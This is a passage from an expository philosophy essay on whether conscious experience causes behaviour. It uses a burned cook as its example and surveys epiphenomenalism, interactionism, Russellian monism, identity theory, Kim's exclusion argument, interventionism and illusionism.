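Epiphenomenalists can set out their view in a simple diagram, in which each arrow means "causes":

```
      pain
       ↑
brain event 1  →  brain event 2  →  brain event 3  →  movement
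```

In the cook's case, brain event 1 is the brain's response to the burn. It causes the pain and, separately, brain event 2, which leads by further steps to the cook using the cloth. An interactionist would draw one arrow from brain event 1 to the pain and another from the pain to brain event 2. Both diagrams are compatible with the claim that the cook would not have become wary without the pain, just as there would probably have been no storm if the barometer had not fallen.

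People can find out which diagram is right for a barometer by jamming the needle and seeing that the storm arrives anyway. Biologists can cut off the tails of parent mice and find that the offspring have tails of the usual length, so the parents' genes, not their tails, must be responsible. But nobody can take away the cook's pain and leave brain event 1 exactly as it was, because any drug that stops the pain also changes the brain. The two diagrams differ only in that the interactionist's brain event 2 has no sufficient physical cause immediately before it. Detecting that would take a very precise study of neurons, so the dispute again depends on causal completeness.

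Epiphenomenalists also draw on an observation by Wilhelm Wundt, one of the founders of experimental psychology, that even a simple sensation, such as heat in the palm, accompanies very complicated nerve processes. Responding to the heat by fetching a cloth takes complicated brain activity too. On the epiphenomenalist view, the first complex brain event causes the second directly. Interactionists place a simple sensation between them, which has to cause something complex even though the first brain event was complex enough to do this itself. This favours epiphenomenalism only slightly, because simple causes often have complicated effects, as when somebody presses a switch and starts a factory, and the sensation might act together with other brain activity.

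The claim that brain activity causes pain raises its own difficulty for epiphenomenalists. A real steam whistle uses up steam, but they have to say that producing pain uses no energy, because any energy used would disappear from the physical world. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a one-way action of body on mind is liable to conflict with Newton's third law, which requires every action to have an equal reaction. Epiphenomenalists can reply that the law is about forces between bodies, and that no force acts on a pain. But then the link between brain and pain is unlike any other causal link that scientists have described.

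### Mary and the case that experience is not physical

The diagram assumes that the pain is not simply brain event 1. Causal completeness does not support that assumption, and someone who rejects it has no reason to be an epiphenomenalist. Jackson (1982) gave the best-known argument for the assumption, the knowledge argument, in *Epiphenomenal Qualia*.

Jackson imagines Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has studied the world through a black-and-white television. She learns all the physical information there is about colour vision. Jackson includes under "physical information" everything in physics, chemistry and biology, along with the causal role that each brain state plays. Mary knows, for example, how light from a clear sky affects the eye and eventually makes somebody say "The sky is blue". One day she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato.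 The argument runs:

1. Before her release, Mary had all the physical information about seeing red.
2. On her release, she learns something about seeing red.
3. So some information about seeing red is not physical.

Jackson makes the same point with Fred, who sorts ripe tomatoes into two piles because he sees two colours where other people see one. Scientists might learn exactly how Fred's eyes and brain separate the two groups of wavelengths without learning what the extra colour looks like. Jackson preferred these arguments to the zombie argument because many people sincerely deny that zombies are possible, but few would deny that Mary learns something.

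Physicalists have replied to this argument in several ways. The philosopher Laurence Nemirow, and later David Lewis, argued that Mary gains abilities, such as recognising and imagining red, but learns no new fact. Others say that she learns a fact she already knew in a new way, as a chemist who knows everything about H2O might be surprised to hear that it is what people call water. A third reply is that people who imagine Mary fail to imagine her knowing every physical fact, and that someone who did know them all might be able to work out what red looks like.

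Jackson himself later accepted something like the third reply. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he compares experience with motion. If moving is nothing more than being in different places at different times, then anyone who knows where a thing is at every moment can deduce how it moves, even though a list of positions doesn't look like motion. He now thinks somebody could in principle deduce the redness of red from enough information about the physical world, so the knowledge argument fails. His change of mind doesn't refute the argument, but it shows that a person can find Mary's surprise compelling and still think it proves nothing about what experience is.

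If the argument succeeds, it is hard to see how experience could affect behaviour. Mary could already explain, from inside the room, how people come to talk about colours. She could have predicted that her own mouth would form the words "so that's what red is like" on the day she got out. Whatever she learns outside therefore isn't needed to explain anything anybody says or does.

In 1982, Jackson accepted this consequence, but his claim was narrower than Huxley's. He argued only that certain properties of mental states, such as the hurtfulness of pain, might make no difference to the physical world, not that the states themselves have no effects. The cook's pain might still cause a yelp, and its hurtfulness might affect other mental states, such as the cook's awareness of that hurtfulness.

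Jackson answered the complaint that idle qualities explain nothing and have no place in science by saying that humans evolved to understand what helps them survive. He imagines intelligent sea slugs on the ocean floor whose sciences work well within their narrow surroundings. Some slugs wrongly insist that those sciences can in principle describe everything, and humans might be in the same position. This is a reasonable warning against overconfidence, but the same reply could defend belief in any mysterious thing. Any reason to believe in idle experiences in particular has to come from Jackson's argument about Mary.

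### The charge of absurdity

Many people reject epiphenomenalism because it seems obviously false that the cook would have done everything the same way without feeling anything. *Giving Up on Consciousness as the Ghost in the Machine* (Halligan and Oakley, 2021) collects philosophers' verdicts on it, including "a disgrace", "unintelligible" and "truly incredible".

The philosopher Helen Yetter-Chappell, who defends epiphenomenalism today, agrees that such a surprising view needs some explanation. She says that people never directly detect causation but infer it when they notice one event quickly following another. On a big enough screen, a tennis racket seems to send a ball over the net, although the picture consists only of pixels changing colour. When spectators do a wave in a stadium, something seems to travel round the stands. In Jackson's example, from a western, Lee Marvin's fist crosses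 the screen and John Wayne's head jerks back. The image of the fist has no effect on the image of the head, because the film and the projector produce both.

These examples show that an impression of causation can mislead, but not that it does so in the case of pain. Cinema audiences reject the impression that one image on the screen causes the next because they know about the projector. Nobody has similar knowledge of how brain activity produces pain as something separate from that activity. Epiphenomenalists have only their two premises, that the physical world is complete and that experience is not physical. Anyone who is more certain that pain affects what people do than that both premises are true can reject one of the premises.

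A related worry is that epiphenomenalism would make people spectators of their own bodies. Epiphenomenalists can answer that the brain is in a different state when the cook lifts an arm than when somebody else lifts it, and that the two states produce different feelings. This explains the feeling of control, but it doesn't give that feeling the role in controlling the body that the critics wanted it to have.

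So the charge of absurdity counts against epiphenomenalism but does not refute it. The objections about how experiences that have no effects could have evolved, and how anybody could know about them, are more serious. David Chalmers, the philosopher who did most to make zombies well known, has expressed qualified sympathy for epiphenomenalism, writing that it "is counterintuitive, but the alternatives are more than counterintuitive".

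### When psychologists call consciousness epiphenomenal

Psychologists sometimes use "epiphenomenal" more loosely. In *Consciousness Explained*, Daniel Dennett distinguishes the strict sense, in which an epiphenomenon has no effects on anything physical, from a looser sense, in which it has effects but plays no part in the system's job. Huxley's whistle is an epiphenomenon only in the looser sense, because it makes a noise but doesn't help to pull the train.

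Halligan and Oakley argue that the brain carries out perception, memory, decision and planning without consciousness. In their theory, a set of brain systems then selects some of the results and assembles them into a continuously updated "personal narrative". The brain can communicate parts of this narrative to other people, mainly in speech, and people benefit from sharing it. Awareness accompanies the narrative but influences neither it nor anything else in the brain.

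People who hold that awareness has no effects rely largely on cases in which someone has an ability without the awareness that usually goes with it. Examples include blindsight and visual neglect, a disorder in which people with brain damage ignore one side of space. They also cite the psychologist Daniel Wegner, who argued that people feel they have willed an action when a thought comes just before it and fits it, and no other cause is obvious. In some cases, such as automatic writing and some hypnotic effects, people act without feeling that they have. These findings are evidence that people can do a good deal without awareness and are poor judges of what causes their actions. They are consistent with the view that awareness has no effects, but they don't establish it, because a person who is wrong about the cause of one action can be right about the cause of another.

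Halligan and Oakley call their position "epiphenomenal property dualism", which suggests that consciousness has no effects at all. Yet some of their comparisons fit a different view. They liken awareness to the redness of blood, which results from how blood carries oxygen but has no function of its own. Redness still has effects, since it changes the light that reaches a nurse's eye and may lead the nurse to reach for a bandage. They also say that there is no digestive process separate from the workings of the gut. But digestion has effects, and if consciousness is related to the brain in the same way, it has whatever effects the brain processes have. The evidence they cite therefore favours the looser claim that conscious processing does less than people think.

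### Interactionism

Interactionists think that the pain really does make the cook more careful, so they reject the completeness of physics, the claim that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause. Descartes thought the soul pushed on the pineal gland. Later interactionists have mostly looked for a way for the mind to affect the brain without exerting a force on it.

The neurophysiologist John Eccles, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on nerve cells, developed one such view with Popper in *The Self and Its Brain*. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, describe the proposed mechanism. When an impulse arrives at a synapse, the junction between two neurons, the first cell only sometimes releases a packet of chemical transmitter. Eccles took this to be a matter of chance and proposed that the mind selects among the outcomes that physics already allows, and so adds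 no energy. Later, with the physicist Friedrich Beck, he attributed the chance to quantum effects in the cell's membrane and proposed that mental units called "psychons" each act on a bundle of about 100 neurons.

A mind that adds no energy to the brain still interferes with physics if it changes the odds of physical events. Suppose that a synapse releases transmitter in response to 30 per cent of impulses, and that an intention to move raises this rate to 40 per cent. Experimenters would need about 200 impulses to notice the change. If the intention raised the rate only to 30.1 per cent, they would need about two million. But a bias that small could matter if it acted on many synapses together. Across a million impulses reaching a bundle of neurons, it would cause about 1,000 extra releases, while chance alone typically moves the total by about 460. Such an influence could therefore go unnoticed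 for a long time, though there is no evidence that it exists. If the mind left all the odds unchanged, it is hard to see what it would contribute.

Tom Froese's irruption theory (2023) likewise gives consciousness a role when physical conditions leave several futures open, which he thinks happens where activity is most disordered. Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff have proposed that quantum events in microtubules, tiny tubes inside neurons, give rise to conscious choice and insight. Their proposal requires new physics but nothing non-physical. It is highly contested, partly because many physicists doubt that delicate quantum states could last long enough in warm, wet tissue. Bishop and Nasuto welcome all three proposals for resisting epiphenomenalism, but leave it to future research to determine whether any of the mechanisms works.

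Brownstein (2025), in *On the Causal Efficacy of Qualia*, suggests that experience helps to settle which of the possibilities described by quantum mechanics becomes actual. In quantum mechanics, one equation describes how a set of possibilities develops over time, and a further principle, the Born rule, gives the probability that each will become actual. Brownstein leaves the equation unchanged but accepts that experience would have to change the probabilities, so the Born rule would need correcting.

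Brownstein turns this into an argument against zombies. People write about the blueness of the ocean, and Brownstein holds that information about blueness must pass from experience into the physical world. A zombie could write the same things only if its particles happened to start in exactly the arrangement that would produce that writing without experience, a coincidence of the kind physicists call fine-tuning. On this argument, such a zombie is possible but extremely unlikely.

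The argument assumes that ordinary brain processes alone could not produce the sentence, but there is little reason to accept this. Light from the sea affects particular cells in the eye, and years of learning connect the resulting brain activity with the word "blue". No special arrangement of particles is necessary. Physicists have found no departure from the Born rule in laboratory tests, although these tests used systems such as single photons, not waking brains. Still, unlike most dualists, Brownstein has made a claim about physics that better experiments could contradict.

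In *Avoiding Epiphenomenalism in Theories of Consciousness* (2025, revised 2026), Ohmura and Kuniyoshi argue against completeness, the claim that every physical event has a physical cause, without adding any new influence on matter. They say that physical laws describe how one state of a system develops into the next and don't distinguish causes from effects, so completeness is something philosophers have added to physics. A causal model, by contrast, shows what would change if somebody intervened on one part of a system. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi think such a model can include mental causes even though physical states alone determine all later physical states. In their model, the large-scale state of a system acts on its own small parts through feedback.

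Ohmura and Kuniyoshi are probably right that completeness goes beyond anything in the equations of physics. But the cook's problem remains, because if earlier physical states determine later ones, they determine that the cook will fetch the cloth. An epiphenomenalist can then restate the whole argument in terms of what determines what, without the word "cause". The mental states in the model are also large-scale patterns in a physical system, so a physicalist could accept them. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi take no position on the felt quality of experience considered by itself, which is what epiphenomenalists say has no effects.

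Dennett (1993), in *Living on the Edge*, objects to dualism more generally. He concedes that nobody could definitively refute it, but calls it "a way of giving up" because it puts something inexplicable into a theory, as if a scientist had written "and then a miracle happens" halfway through. He was replying to the philosopher John Foster, who had suggested that a non-physical mind might select between physically possible states or alter their probabilities. Foster asked why dualists should have to explain things more deeply than materialists do, and Dennett answered that he would settle for any worked-out explanation of anything about the mind. Eccles and Brownstein meet this demand better than Foster because they propose where the mind acts, but neither has yet explained an observation that ordinary neuroscience could not.

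### Russellian monism

Interactionists look for a gap in physics where experience could act. Russellian monists think no gap is necessary, because physics describes what matter does but not what it is apart from its effects. For example, physicists describe an electron's charge by how it attracts and repels other things, and its mass by how hard it is to accelerate. In 1927, Bertrand Russell argued that physics reveals only the structure of matter, and that in perception people learn something more about the matter of their own brains. Russellian monists propose that experience, or some simpler ingredient of it, is the inner nature that has this structure.

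If they are right, the cook's pain is part of the inner nature of the brain event and contributes to everything that event causes. The pain is then not a by-product without effects, and it doesn't compete with the neural cause. The physical world can be causally complete and Mary can still have something to learn, because all her physical information was about structure. Chalmers has become more sympathetic to this view over the years.

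David Lewis's argument against the knowledge argument also threatens the idea that nonphysical experience affects behaviour. Suppose that tasting Vegemite, a salty yeast spread, gives people nonphysical information, which could be either V1 or V2. The taste produces some physical state, P, such as the brain activity behind a grimace. P could result from V1 under one law or from V2 under a different law, with every physical fact the same in both cases. So it makes no physical difference which one the taste is. Lewis thought that experience obviously does make a difference, and he concluded that there is no such nonphysical information.

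In 1993, the philosopher Denis Robinson showed that the same reasoning applies to matter in general. Suppose a quark could have either of two inner natures, I1 or I2. With I1 and one set of laws, or I2 and another, it would behave in exactly the same way and physicists would make exactly the same measurements. Which inner nature it has therefore seems to make no difference to anything in physics. If the pain is an inner nature of this kind, it seems to have no more effect on behaviour than Huxley's whistle has on the locomotive.

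A Russellian monist can answer that Lewis's test is too strict. Water drives Block's hydraulic computer, even though an electrical machine could produce the same output. Likewise, I1 might cause the quark's behaviour even if something else could have taken its place. The comparison is imperfect because a mechanic can tell water from electricity by means other than the output, whereas no measurement could distinguish I1 from I2. People who think a cause must make a detectable difference will say that the inner nature causes nothing. Others will say that something must have the structure physics describes, and that whatever has it does the causing.

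Even this answer may not work for the cook's pain. A quark presumably keeps the same inner nature all the time, but the pain came on suddenly and later stopped, and there is no quality that people experience all the time. So no single particle's inner nature can be the pain. The pain would have to come from how many particles are arranged and interact, which the neural account already describes.

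## Views on which experience is brain activity

Physicalists think that the cook's pain is nothing over and above the brain activity, whereas Russellian monists and interactionists both try to find a place for it beyond that activity. Physicalists disagree among themselves about whether "the pain" and "the brain activity" are two names for one thing, and their answer affects whether they can say that the pain makes the cook careful.

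### Pain as a brain event

The simplest physicalist view is the identity theory, which holds that experience is brain activity. The philosophers U. T. Place and J. J. C. Smart gave it its modern form in the 1950s. They compared experience to lightning, which turned out to be an electrical discharge. If the discharge splits a tree, the lightning splits it, because they are the same event. Likewise, if an experience is brain activity, it causes whatever that activity causes.

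In the same way, if the cook's pain is a neural event, it causes whatever that event causes, including the wariness and the trip to fetch a cloth. On this view, the epiphenomenalists' diagram, with one arrow from brain event 1 to the pain and another to brain event 2, shows one event as two. The neural explanation of the wariness already includes the pain, described in neural terms.

Philosophers long used "C-fibres firing" as a stand-in for the neural event that these views identify with pain. C-fibres are slow nerve fibres that carry signals of damage from the body to the spinal cord. The real event must be something else, because people with complete spinal injuries feel nothing when laser heat excites the nerves in their legs.

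Brain recordings alone cannot show that the theory is true. However closely some activity goes with pain, an epiphenomenalist can say that the activity causes the pain. Smart answered that one thing is simpler than two things and a special law to connect them. David Papineau gives a stronger reason in *Thinking about Consciousness* (2002), using most of the four-step argument against experience as a cause:

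1. Conscious events, such as the cook's pain, have physical effects.
2. Every physical effect has a full cause in its purely physical history.
3. The physical effects of conscious events do not always have two distinct sufficient causes.
4. So conscious events are physical.

Papineau and the epiphenomenalists agree that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause, and that movements do not routinely have a second, separate cause. Papineau argues that since experience causes movement, it is the neural cause, while epiphenomenalists argue that since experience is something other than the neural cause, it does not cause movement. Both arguments are valid, so the choice between them depends on whether it is more certain that pain affects what people do or that pain is not physical.

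Papineau also explains why pain might seem non-physical even if it is physical. The cook's memory of the burn contains a faint copy of the pain, but a neuroscientist's thought about the cook's brain does not. The two thoughts are so different that they seem to be about different things.

Identity theorists need some explanation of this kind because pain differs from lightning in one respect, as Saul Kripke argued in 1970. Heat is the motion of molecules, and people who seem to imagine heat without that motion are really imagining something else that produces the feeling of heat. The same explanation doesn't work for pain, because anything that feels like pain is pain. Papineau's explanation avoids this problem because it concerns how people think about pain and doesn't require them to have mistaken something else for it. It weakens the main reason for doubting that pain is a brain event,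 though it doesn't prove that pain is one.

### Many brain states for one mental state

Hilary Putnam raised a different objection in the 1960s. If pain is a particular kind of activity in a mammal's brain, then an octopus, whose brain is built very differently, cannot be in pain. Putnam thought it more likely that pain is whatever state is caused by injury and leads to avoidance, distress and so on. Different physical states can play the same role, as springs and quartz crystals can both keep time. Philosophers call this multiple realisation, and say that the physical state "realises" the mental one.

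If state N1 realises pain in the cook and a different state, N2, realises it in the octopus, pain cannot be identical with both, because N1 and N2 would then be identical with each other. Many physicalists concluded that mental properties are distinct from physical properties but depend on them completely, a view called non-reductive physicalism.

Putnam's multiple realisation argument is more convincing for beliefs than for pains. Two people can both believe that a handle is hot even if their neurons are wired differently, but nobody knows whether an octopus in pain feels what a human in pain feels. An identity theorist can say that human pain is one kind of brain activity and octopus pain another. In 1999, William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale pointed out that neuroscientists routinely treat areas in different brains, and even in different species, as the same area. If brain states can be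 classified as loosely as mental states, there may be less multiple realisation than Putnam supposed.

Donald Davidson made a similar separation in 1970. He held that every mental event is a physical event, but that no strict laws connect the mental with the physical. He also thought that causes and effects must fall under strict laws, so the laws covering the cook's pain had to be physical. He called this view anomalous monism.

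Many philosophers objected that Davidson's mental events are causes only because of their physical properties. Ernest Sosa gave the example of a loud gunshot that kills somebody. The shot causes the death, but the victim would have died even if the gun had had a silencer. The painfulness of the cook's pain might be like the loudness of the shot. Davidson replied that events cause other events, and that it is a mistake to ask which of their properties do the causing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism* describes a defence by Cynthia and Graham Macdonald, who say that explanations in terms of reasons also pick out patterns of their own. But in some sense the bullet's speed clearly mattered to the victim's death and the noise didn't, and Davidson's critics want to know whether the painfulness is like the speed or the noise.

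So physicalists still face the problem, even though they have given up immaterial minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* explains that the question has become how mental properties can matter to what the body does.

### Kim's exclusion argument

Jaegwon Kim turned this question into an argument against non-reductive physicalism. It relies on supervenience: one set of properties supervenes on another if the first cannot vary unless the second does. The picture on a screen supervenes on the pixels because it cannot change unless some pixel does, although different pixels could show the same face. Likewise, if experience supervenes on the brain, the cook cannot stop hurting unless something in the cook's brain changes. Zombies are then impossible, because they would differ from people in experience without differing physically.

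For the cook, the argument runs as follows.

1. The pain supervenes on the cook's brain state, so that being in that state guarantees being in pain.
2. The pain is not identical with the brain state.
3. The brain state is a sufficient cause of the next brain state, which leads to the cook's fetching the cloth.
4. If an event has a sufficient cause, nothing distinct that happens at the same time also causes it, except where there are two separate causes, as when two gunmen shoot somebody at once.
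5. The pain and the brain state are not a pair of separate causes of that kind.
6. So the pain does not cause the next brain state, or the fetching of the cloth.

Saying that the pain causes another mental state, such as the resolve to use a cloth, doesn't help. The resolve supervenes on a later brain state, which the earlier brain state was enough to produce. If so, the earlier state was enough to produce the resolve too.

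Marras and Yli-Vakkuri, in *The "Supervenience Argument"*, point out that Kim meant the argument to show that non-reductive physicalism leads to absurdity, and thought physicalists should give up premise 2. Robb (2013), in *The Identity Theory as a Solution to the Exclusion Problem*, gives it up. He holds that every mental property is a physical property, so no separate physical property can exclude it as a cause. Robb's theory concerns particular instances of properties, such as this pan's heat, rather than heat in general. The cook's pain on a given evening can then be one piece of neural activity, even if someone else's pain is a different piece.

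Non-reductive physicalists usually dispute premise 4 instead. They argue that the two gunmen are independent of each other, whereas the brain state could not have occurred without the pain. *Kim on Causal Exclusion* objects that Kim never says precisely what would make two causes independent. Kim's answer is that depending on a cause does not make something a cause. He wrote that the pain would have to "ride piggyback on physical causal chains", and asked what would entitle it to do so.

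### What a test for idleness would require

Larry Shapiro and Elliott Sober think that Kim is demanding something impossible. They begin with the biologist August Weismann's nineteenth-century experiment on mouse tails, which succeeded in showing that something has no effect. Weismann changed the parents' tails without changing what the parents passed on, so he could see that the parents' tails contributed nothing to the offspring's tails.

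A comparable test of the pain would remove it but leave the brain state that realises it. If the pain supervenes on that brain state, this is impossible, just as we cannot remove the picture from a screen and leave every pixel as it was. Shapiro and Sober conclude that the pain need not contribute anything beyond what the brain state contributes. The objection that the pain has "nothing left to do" relies on a test that makes no sense.

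Only physicalists can use this defence. If the pain is a separate effect of the brain state, as Huxley thought, the test at least makes sense, because a world with different laws could have the brain state without the pain.

Baltimore (2010), in *Defending the piggyback principle against Shapiro and Sober's empirical approach*, supports Kim. The principle is that if a supervening property has no causal powers beyond those of its base, it causes nothing, unless it is identical with the base. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Baltimore argues that there are reasons for thinking mental events cause nothing other than the kind Weismann found for tails. Even if Shapiro and Sober have removed one reason for thinking the pain causes nothing, they still have to give a reason for thinking it causes something.

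### Causes as things that would make a difference

James Woodward's theory of causation seems to provide one. According to interventionism, which he set out in a 2003 book, one thing causes another if an intervention on the first would change the second. The intervention must not affect the second except through the first, and it must not be correlated with other causes of the second. Jamming the barometer's needle is an intervention on the needle, but lowering the air pressure is not, because the pressure also affects the storm.

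The pain seems at first to pass this test. If something had stopped the cook's pain, the cook would have grabbed the handle again. Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, holds that properties can have effects even when they supervene on other properties without being identical to them.

Baumgartner, in *Interventionism and Epiphenomenalism*, argues that Woodward's 2003 definitions lead to the opposite result:

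- Because the pain supervenes on the brain state, anything that changes the pain also changes the brain state.
- The brain state causes the movement. It does not do so by way of the pain, because supervenience is not causation.
- So anything that changes the pain goes along with a change in another cause of the movement.
- An intervention must not do that, so there are no interventions on the pain with respect to the movement.
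- By the definition, the pain does not cause the movement.

Baumgartner thinks the argument is valid but rejects its conclusion that mental properties have no effects. He therefore infers that either the definition of causation is too strict or the pain is not distinct from the brain state underlying it. An identity theorist can accept the second option, because if the pain and the brain state are the same thing, nobody has to change the pain while holding the brain state fixed.

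Woodward later amended the definitions so that an intervention on one thing may also change whatever that thing supervenes on. In *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, Woodward (2022) argues that the realiser should not count as a confounder, a hidden second cause that spoils the experiment. On this view, an experimenter who gives the cook a painkiller changes the pain by changing the brain, and this is still a valid intervention on the pain.

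Baumgartner objects that the amended test cannot distinguish between the two sides. When the cook takes the painkiller and becomes careless, both the pain and the brain state may have caused the earlier care, or the brain state alone may have. Every experiment of this kind would turn out the same either way. The amended definition counts the pain as a cause only because Woodward wrote in an exemption, which an epiphenomenalist has no reason to accept.

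Blanchard (2023), in *The causal efficacy of composites*, describes a case that the amended definition gets wrong. A court convicts only if all three of its judges vote to convict. The first judge votes to convict, and her vote makes her nervous. She doesn't know the verdict. Changing the verdict by changing her vote would change how nervous she is, so the amended definition makes the verdict a cause of her nervousness, although only her vote caused it.

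One could rule this out by requiring a cause to be exactly as specific as its effect needs, which philosophers call proportionality. This condition even seems to favour the pain over its realiser, because the pain matches the behaviour better. Suppose the cook was in brain state N1, but N2 would also have been a pain and led the cook to the cloth. Without N1, the cook might have been in N2 and fetched the cloth anyway, but without the pain, the cook would have been in neither state and left the cloth in the drawer. However, proportionality is too strict as a condition on all causes. Blanchard points out that a gunshot at close range does not always kill, so the condition arguably implies that firing a gun never causes a death.

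If interventionists go back to the strict definitions, they must deny that many things besides pain are causes. A gun's firing supervenes on the states of the gun's particles, and each particle has some influence on the victim's body. Blanchard shows that, by Baumgartner's reasoning, the firing then does not cause the death. Other philosophers have raised the same objection to Kim's original argument. Kim replied that whole objects have powers that their parts lack, since a ten-kilogram table can do things that none of its particles can. This seems right about tables, but a non-reductive physicalist will want to know why a pain cannot have powers of its own too.

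Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024), in *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, give a version of the exclusion argument that needs only the premises that the mental is distinct from the physical and supervenes on it. Because it doesn't need completeness or any premise about double causes, it challenges some dualists as well as physicalists. They suggest weakening supervenience so that a brain state makes a mental state probable without guaranteeing it. The pain could then vary while the brain state stayed the same, which would make interventions on the pain possible in principle. But this solution has a serious drawback for physicalists, because one perfect physical duplicate of the cook could be in pain while another was not.

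### Shared powers

Sydney Shoemaker tried to explain why a pain can count as causing what its neural realiser causes. On his account, a mental property has only the causal powers that its realisers have in common. Suppose the cook's pain has two possible neural realisers, N1 and N2. Both make the cook wince, say "that hurt" and fetch a cloth, but they produce different patterns in a brain scanner. The pain then has the power to produce the wince, the words and the fetching, but not either scanner pattern.

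This removes the competition between causes in Kim's premise 4, because the pain's powers are part of N1's powers, and a part does not compete with its whole. Shoemaker can also say why the pain, rather than N1 in particular, explains the fetching of the cloth. The details that distinguish N1 from N2 made no difference to whether the cloth was fetched.

Kim objected that Shoemaker assumes what he needs to prove. Everyone agrees that the neural states N1 and N2 share certain powers, but an epiphenomenalist will say that those powers belong to the neural states and that the pain has none. Shoemaker's account shows how pain could have effects without competing with the brain, but it can be used to identify pain's powers only if we already accept that pain has some.

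The objection has less force if a mental property just is a causal role, such as making people wince and fetch cloths, because any state that fills that role has the power to cause the behaviour. This seems a reasonable account of beliefs and desires, but it may not explain how a burn feels.

### How much causing is enough

Many replies to Kim rely on the idea that causes are difference-makers. *Mental Causation by Causal Modelling*, a chapter that defends mental causation, describes a problem for this idea. Someone holds an aluminium ladder against a power line and gets an electric shock. The ladder is both conductive and opaque, and the same features of the metal underlie both properties. In many situations where the ladder was not opaque, it would not have conducted electricity either, so the shock seems to depend on the opacity, even though the opacity did not cause it. The chapter offers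 a further condition to separate properties that are relevant to an explanation from those that are not. Without such a condition, the painfulness of the burn might be like the ladder's opacity, seeming to make a difference to behaviour without causing it.

Epiphenomenalists have a broader objection, even if they grant that the cook's behaviour depends on the pain and that "the pain made the cook careful" is true in some sense of "made". They distinguish this from productive causation, in which one event actually brings another about, and they think only physical activity causes things in that way. If they are right, the replies to Kim show only that pain is a cause in a weaker sense than the one people cared about.

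This complaint is fair against anyone who thinks difference-making is a weak substitute for real causation, but it is less clear that any stronger kind of causation exists. Doctors say that smoking causes cancer on the evidence that people who stop smoking get cancer less often, and nobody asks whether smoking also produces cancer in some further sense. If there is a further kind of causation and it exists only in fundamental physics, then neurons lack it too, and pain is no less a cause than they are.

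### What Kim could not save

Kim did think that beliefs and desires cause behaviour, because he thought he could reduce them. To reduce a cook's belief that a handle is hot, we first define it by its causes and effects, roughly as the state that arises from touching hot handles or being warned about them and that leads to caution. Neuroscientists then find the brain state that has these causes and effects in the cook. On a given occasion, having the belief is nothing more than being in that brain state, so the belief causes whatever the brain state causes.

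Kim did not think this would work for felt qualities, such as the way the burn hurts. Part of what people mean by "pain" is the job it does, but no description of that job seems to include how pain feels. In his 2005 book *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough*, he concluded that felt qualities could not be causes. He conceded that the differences between them can matter. A driver has to be able to tell red lights from green ones, but what red looks like doesn't matter to the driving as long as it looks different from green.

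Non-reductive physicalists might insist that the hurtfulness still necessarily depends on the brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that nobody can see why the connection should be necessary, so appealing to it does not explain how the hurtfulness could affect behaviour. As far as explanation goes, these physicalists are in much the same position as epiphenomenalists. Shapiro and Sober disagree with Kim for a different reason. They say that whether a property can be defined by its job has nothing to do with whether it has effects, which experiments should decide. But the experiments they have in mind are interventions, and Baumgartner's objection applies to those.

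Identity theorists can answer more simply that something can be a cause even if nobody understands it. Water put out fires long before anybody knew that it was H2O. If the painfulness of the burn is a feature of the cook's brain activity, it can make the cook wary whether or not anyone can explain why that activity hurts. This is probably the best physicalist defence of the view that felt qualities are causes. It doesn't explain why this activity hurts when other brain activity doesn't, and people who find the identity incredible will treat that as evidence against the identity.

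### Illusionism

Illusionists reject the question of whether the hurtfulness causes anything, because they think there is no such quality. Daniel Dennett defended the idea for decades, and Keith Frankish gave it its current name and a systematic defence in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (2016). Illusionists accept that the cook was burned, that the cook's brain registered the damage, and that this led to distress, complaint and caution. They also accept that the cook is convinced of having felt something private and impossible to put into words. They think the cook has this conviction because the brain misrepresents its own activity.

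Illusionists think that science has to explain why people believe in ineffable feelings, and that once it has, no such feelings will be left to explain. Explaining a stage trick is similar. If a magician seems to saw an assistant in half and put the assistant back together, the explanation has to cover the boxes, the mirrors and why the audience was fooled, but not how the halves were rejoined, since there were no halves. Illusionist accounts of how the brain produces beliefs in ineffable feelings come up again in the discussion of how anyone could know about an experience that has no effects.

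If illusionism is right, there is no separate experience for the exclusion argument to rule out as a cause. The brain's representation of the burn is neural and has ordinary effects, such as making the person say "that hurt". Illusionists can agree that pain, in the everyday sense, makes people careful. They are not epiphenomenalists, because they deny that phenomenal experience exists, whereas epiphenomenalists hold that it exists but has no effects.

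In his 1988 essay *Quining Qualia*, Dennett argued against felt qualities partly through a story about two coffee tasters, Chase and Sanborn, who once loved their company's coffee and no longer do. Chase says the coffee tastes the same but he has stopped liking that taste. Sanborn says his perception has changed, so the coffee no longer gives him the taste he used to like. Neither man can tell which has happened just by attending to the taste, because his memory of the old taste may have shifted too. Tests of their tongues and brains might help, but then the men would be learning about their tastes as anyone else could. Dennett concluded that there is no private quality that its owner knows directly and cannot be wrong about. The story shows that people can be wrong about how their experiences change over time, but it is weaker evidence that they can be wrong about having an experience now.

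Frankish also argues that physicalists cannot settle for a modest version of felt qualities, in which hurtfulness is real but not private, ineffable or beyond scientific explanation. He asks what remains of it apart from the brain's reactions and the tendency to judge that one is in pain, which illusionists accept too. An identity theorist can reply that what remains is the pain, and that the mistake was to describe it as ineffable.

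The standard objection to illusionism is that it denies the most obvious fact there is. Galen Strawson has called the denial of conscious experience the silliest claim anyone has ever made. John Searle argued that a straight stick can look bent in water because its appearance can differ from how it is, but that consciousness allows no such difference. If it seems to the cook that the palm hurts, then it does hurt.

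Illusionists reply that "seems" has two meanings. It can mean that the cook has a painful experience, in which case Searle's argument assumes that there are such experiences. Or it can mean that the cook's brain represents the palm as hurting and the cook judges accordingly, which could happen without the private quality. Critics find this reply maddening because they think the cook is surely doing more than making a judgement. The reply shows that Searle's argument isn't a proof, but it doesn't make illusionism easier to believe.

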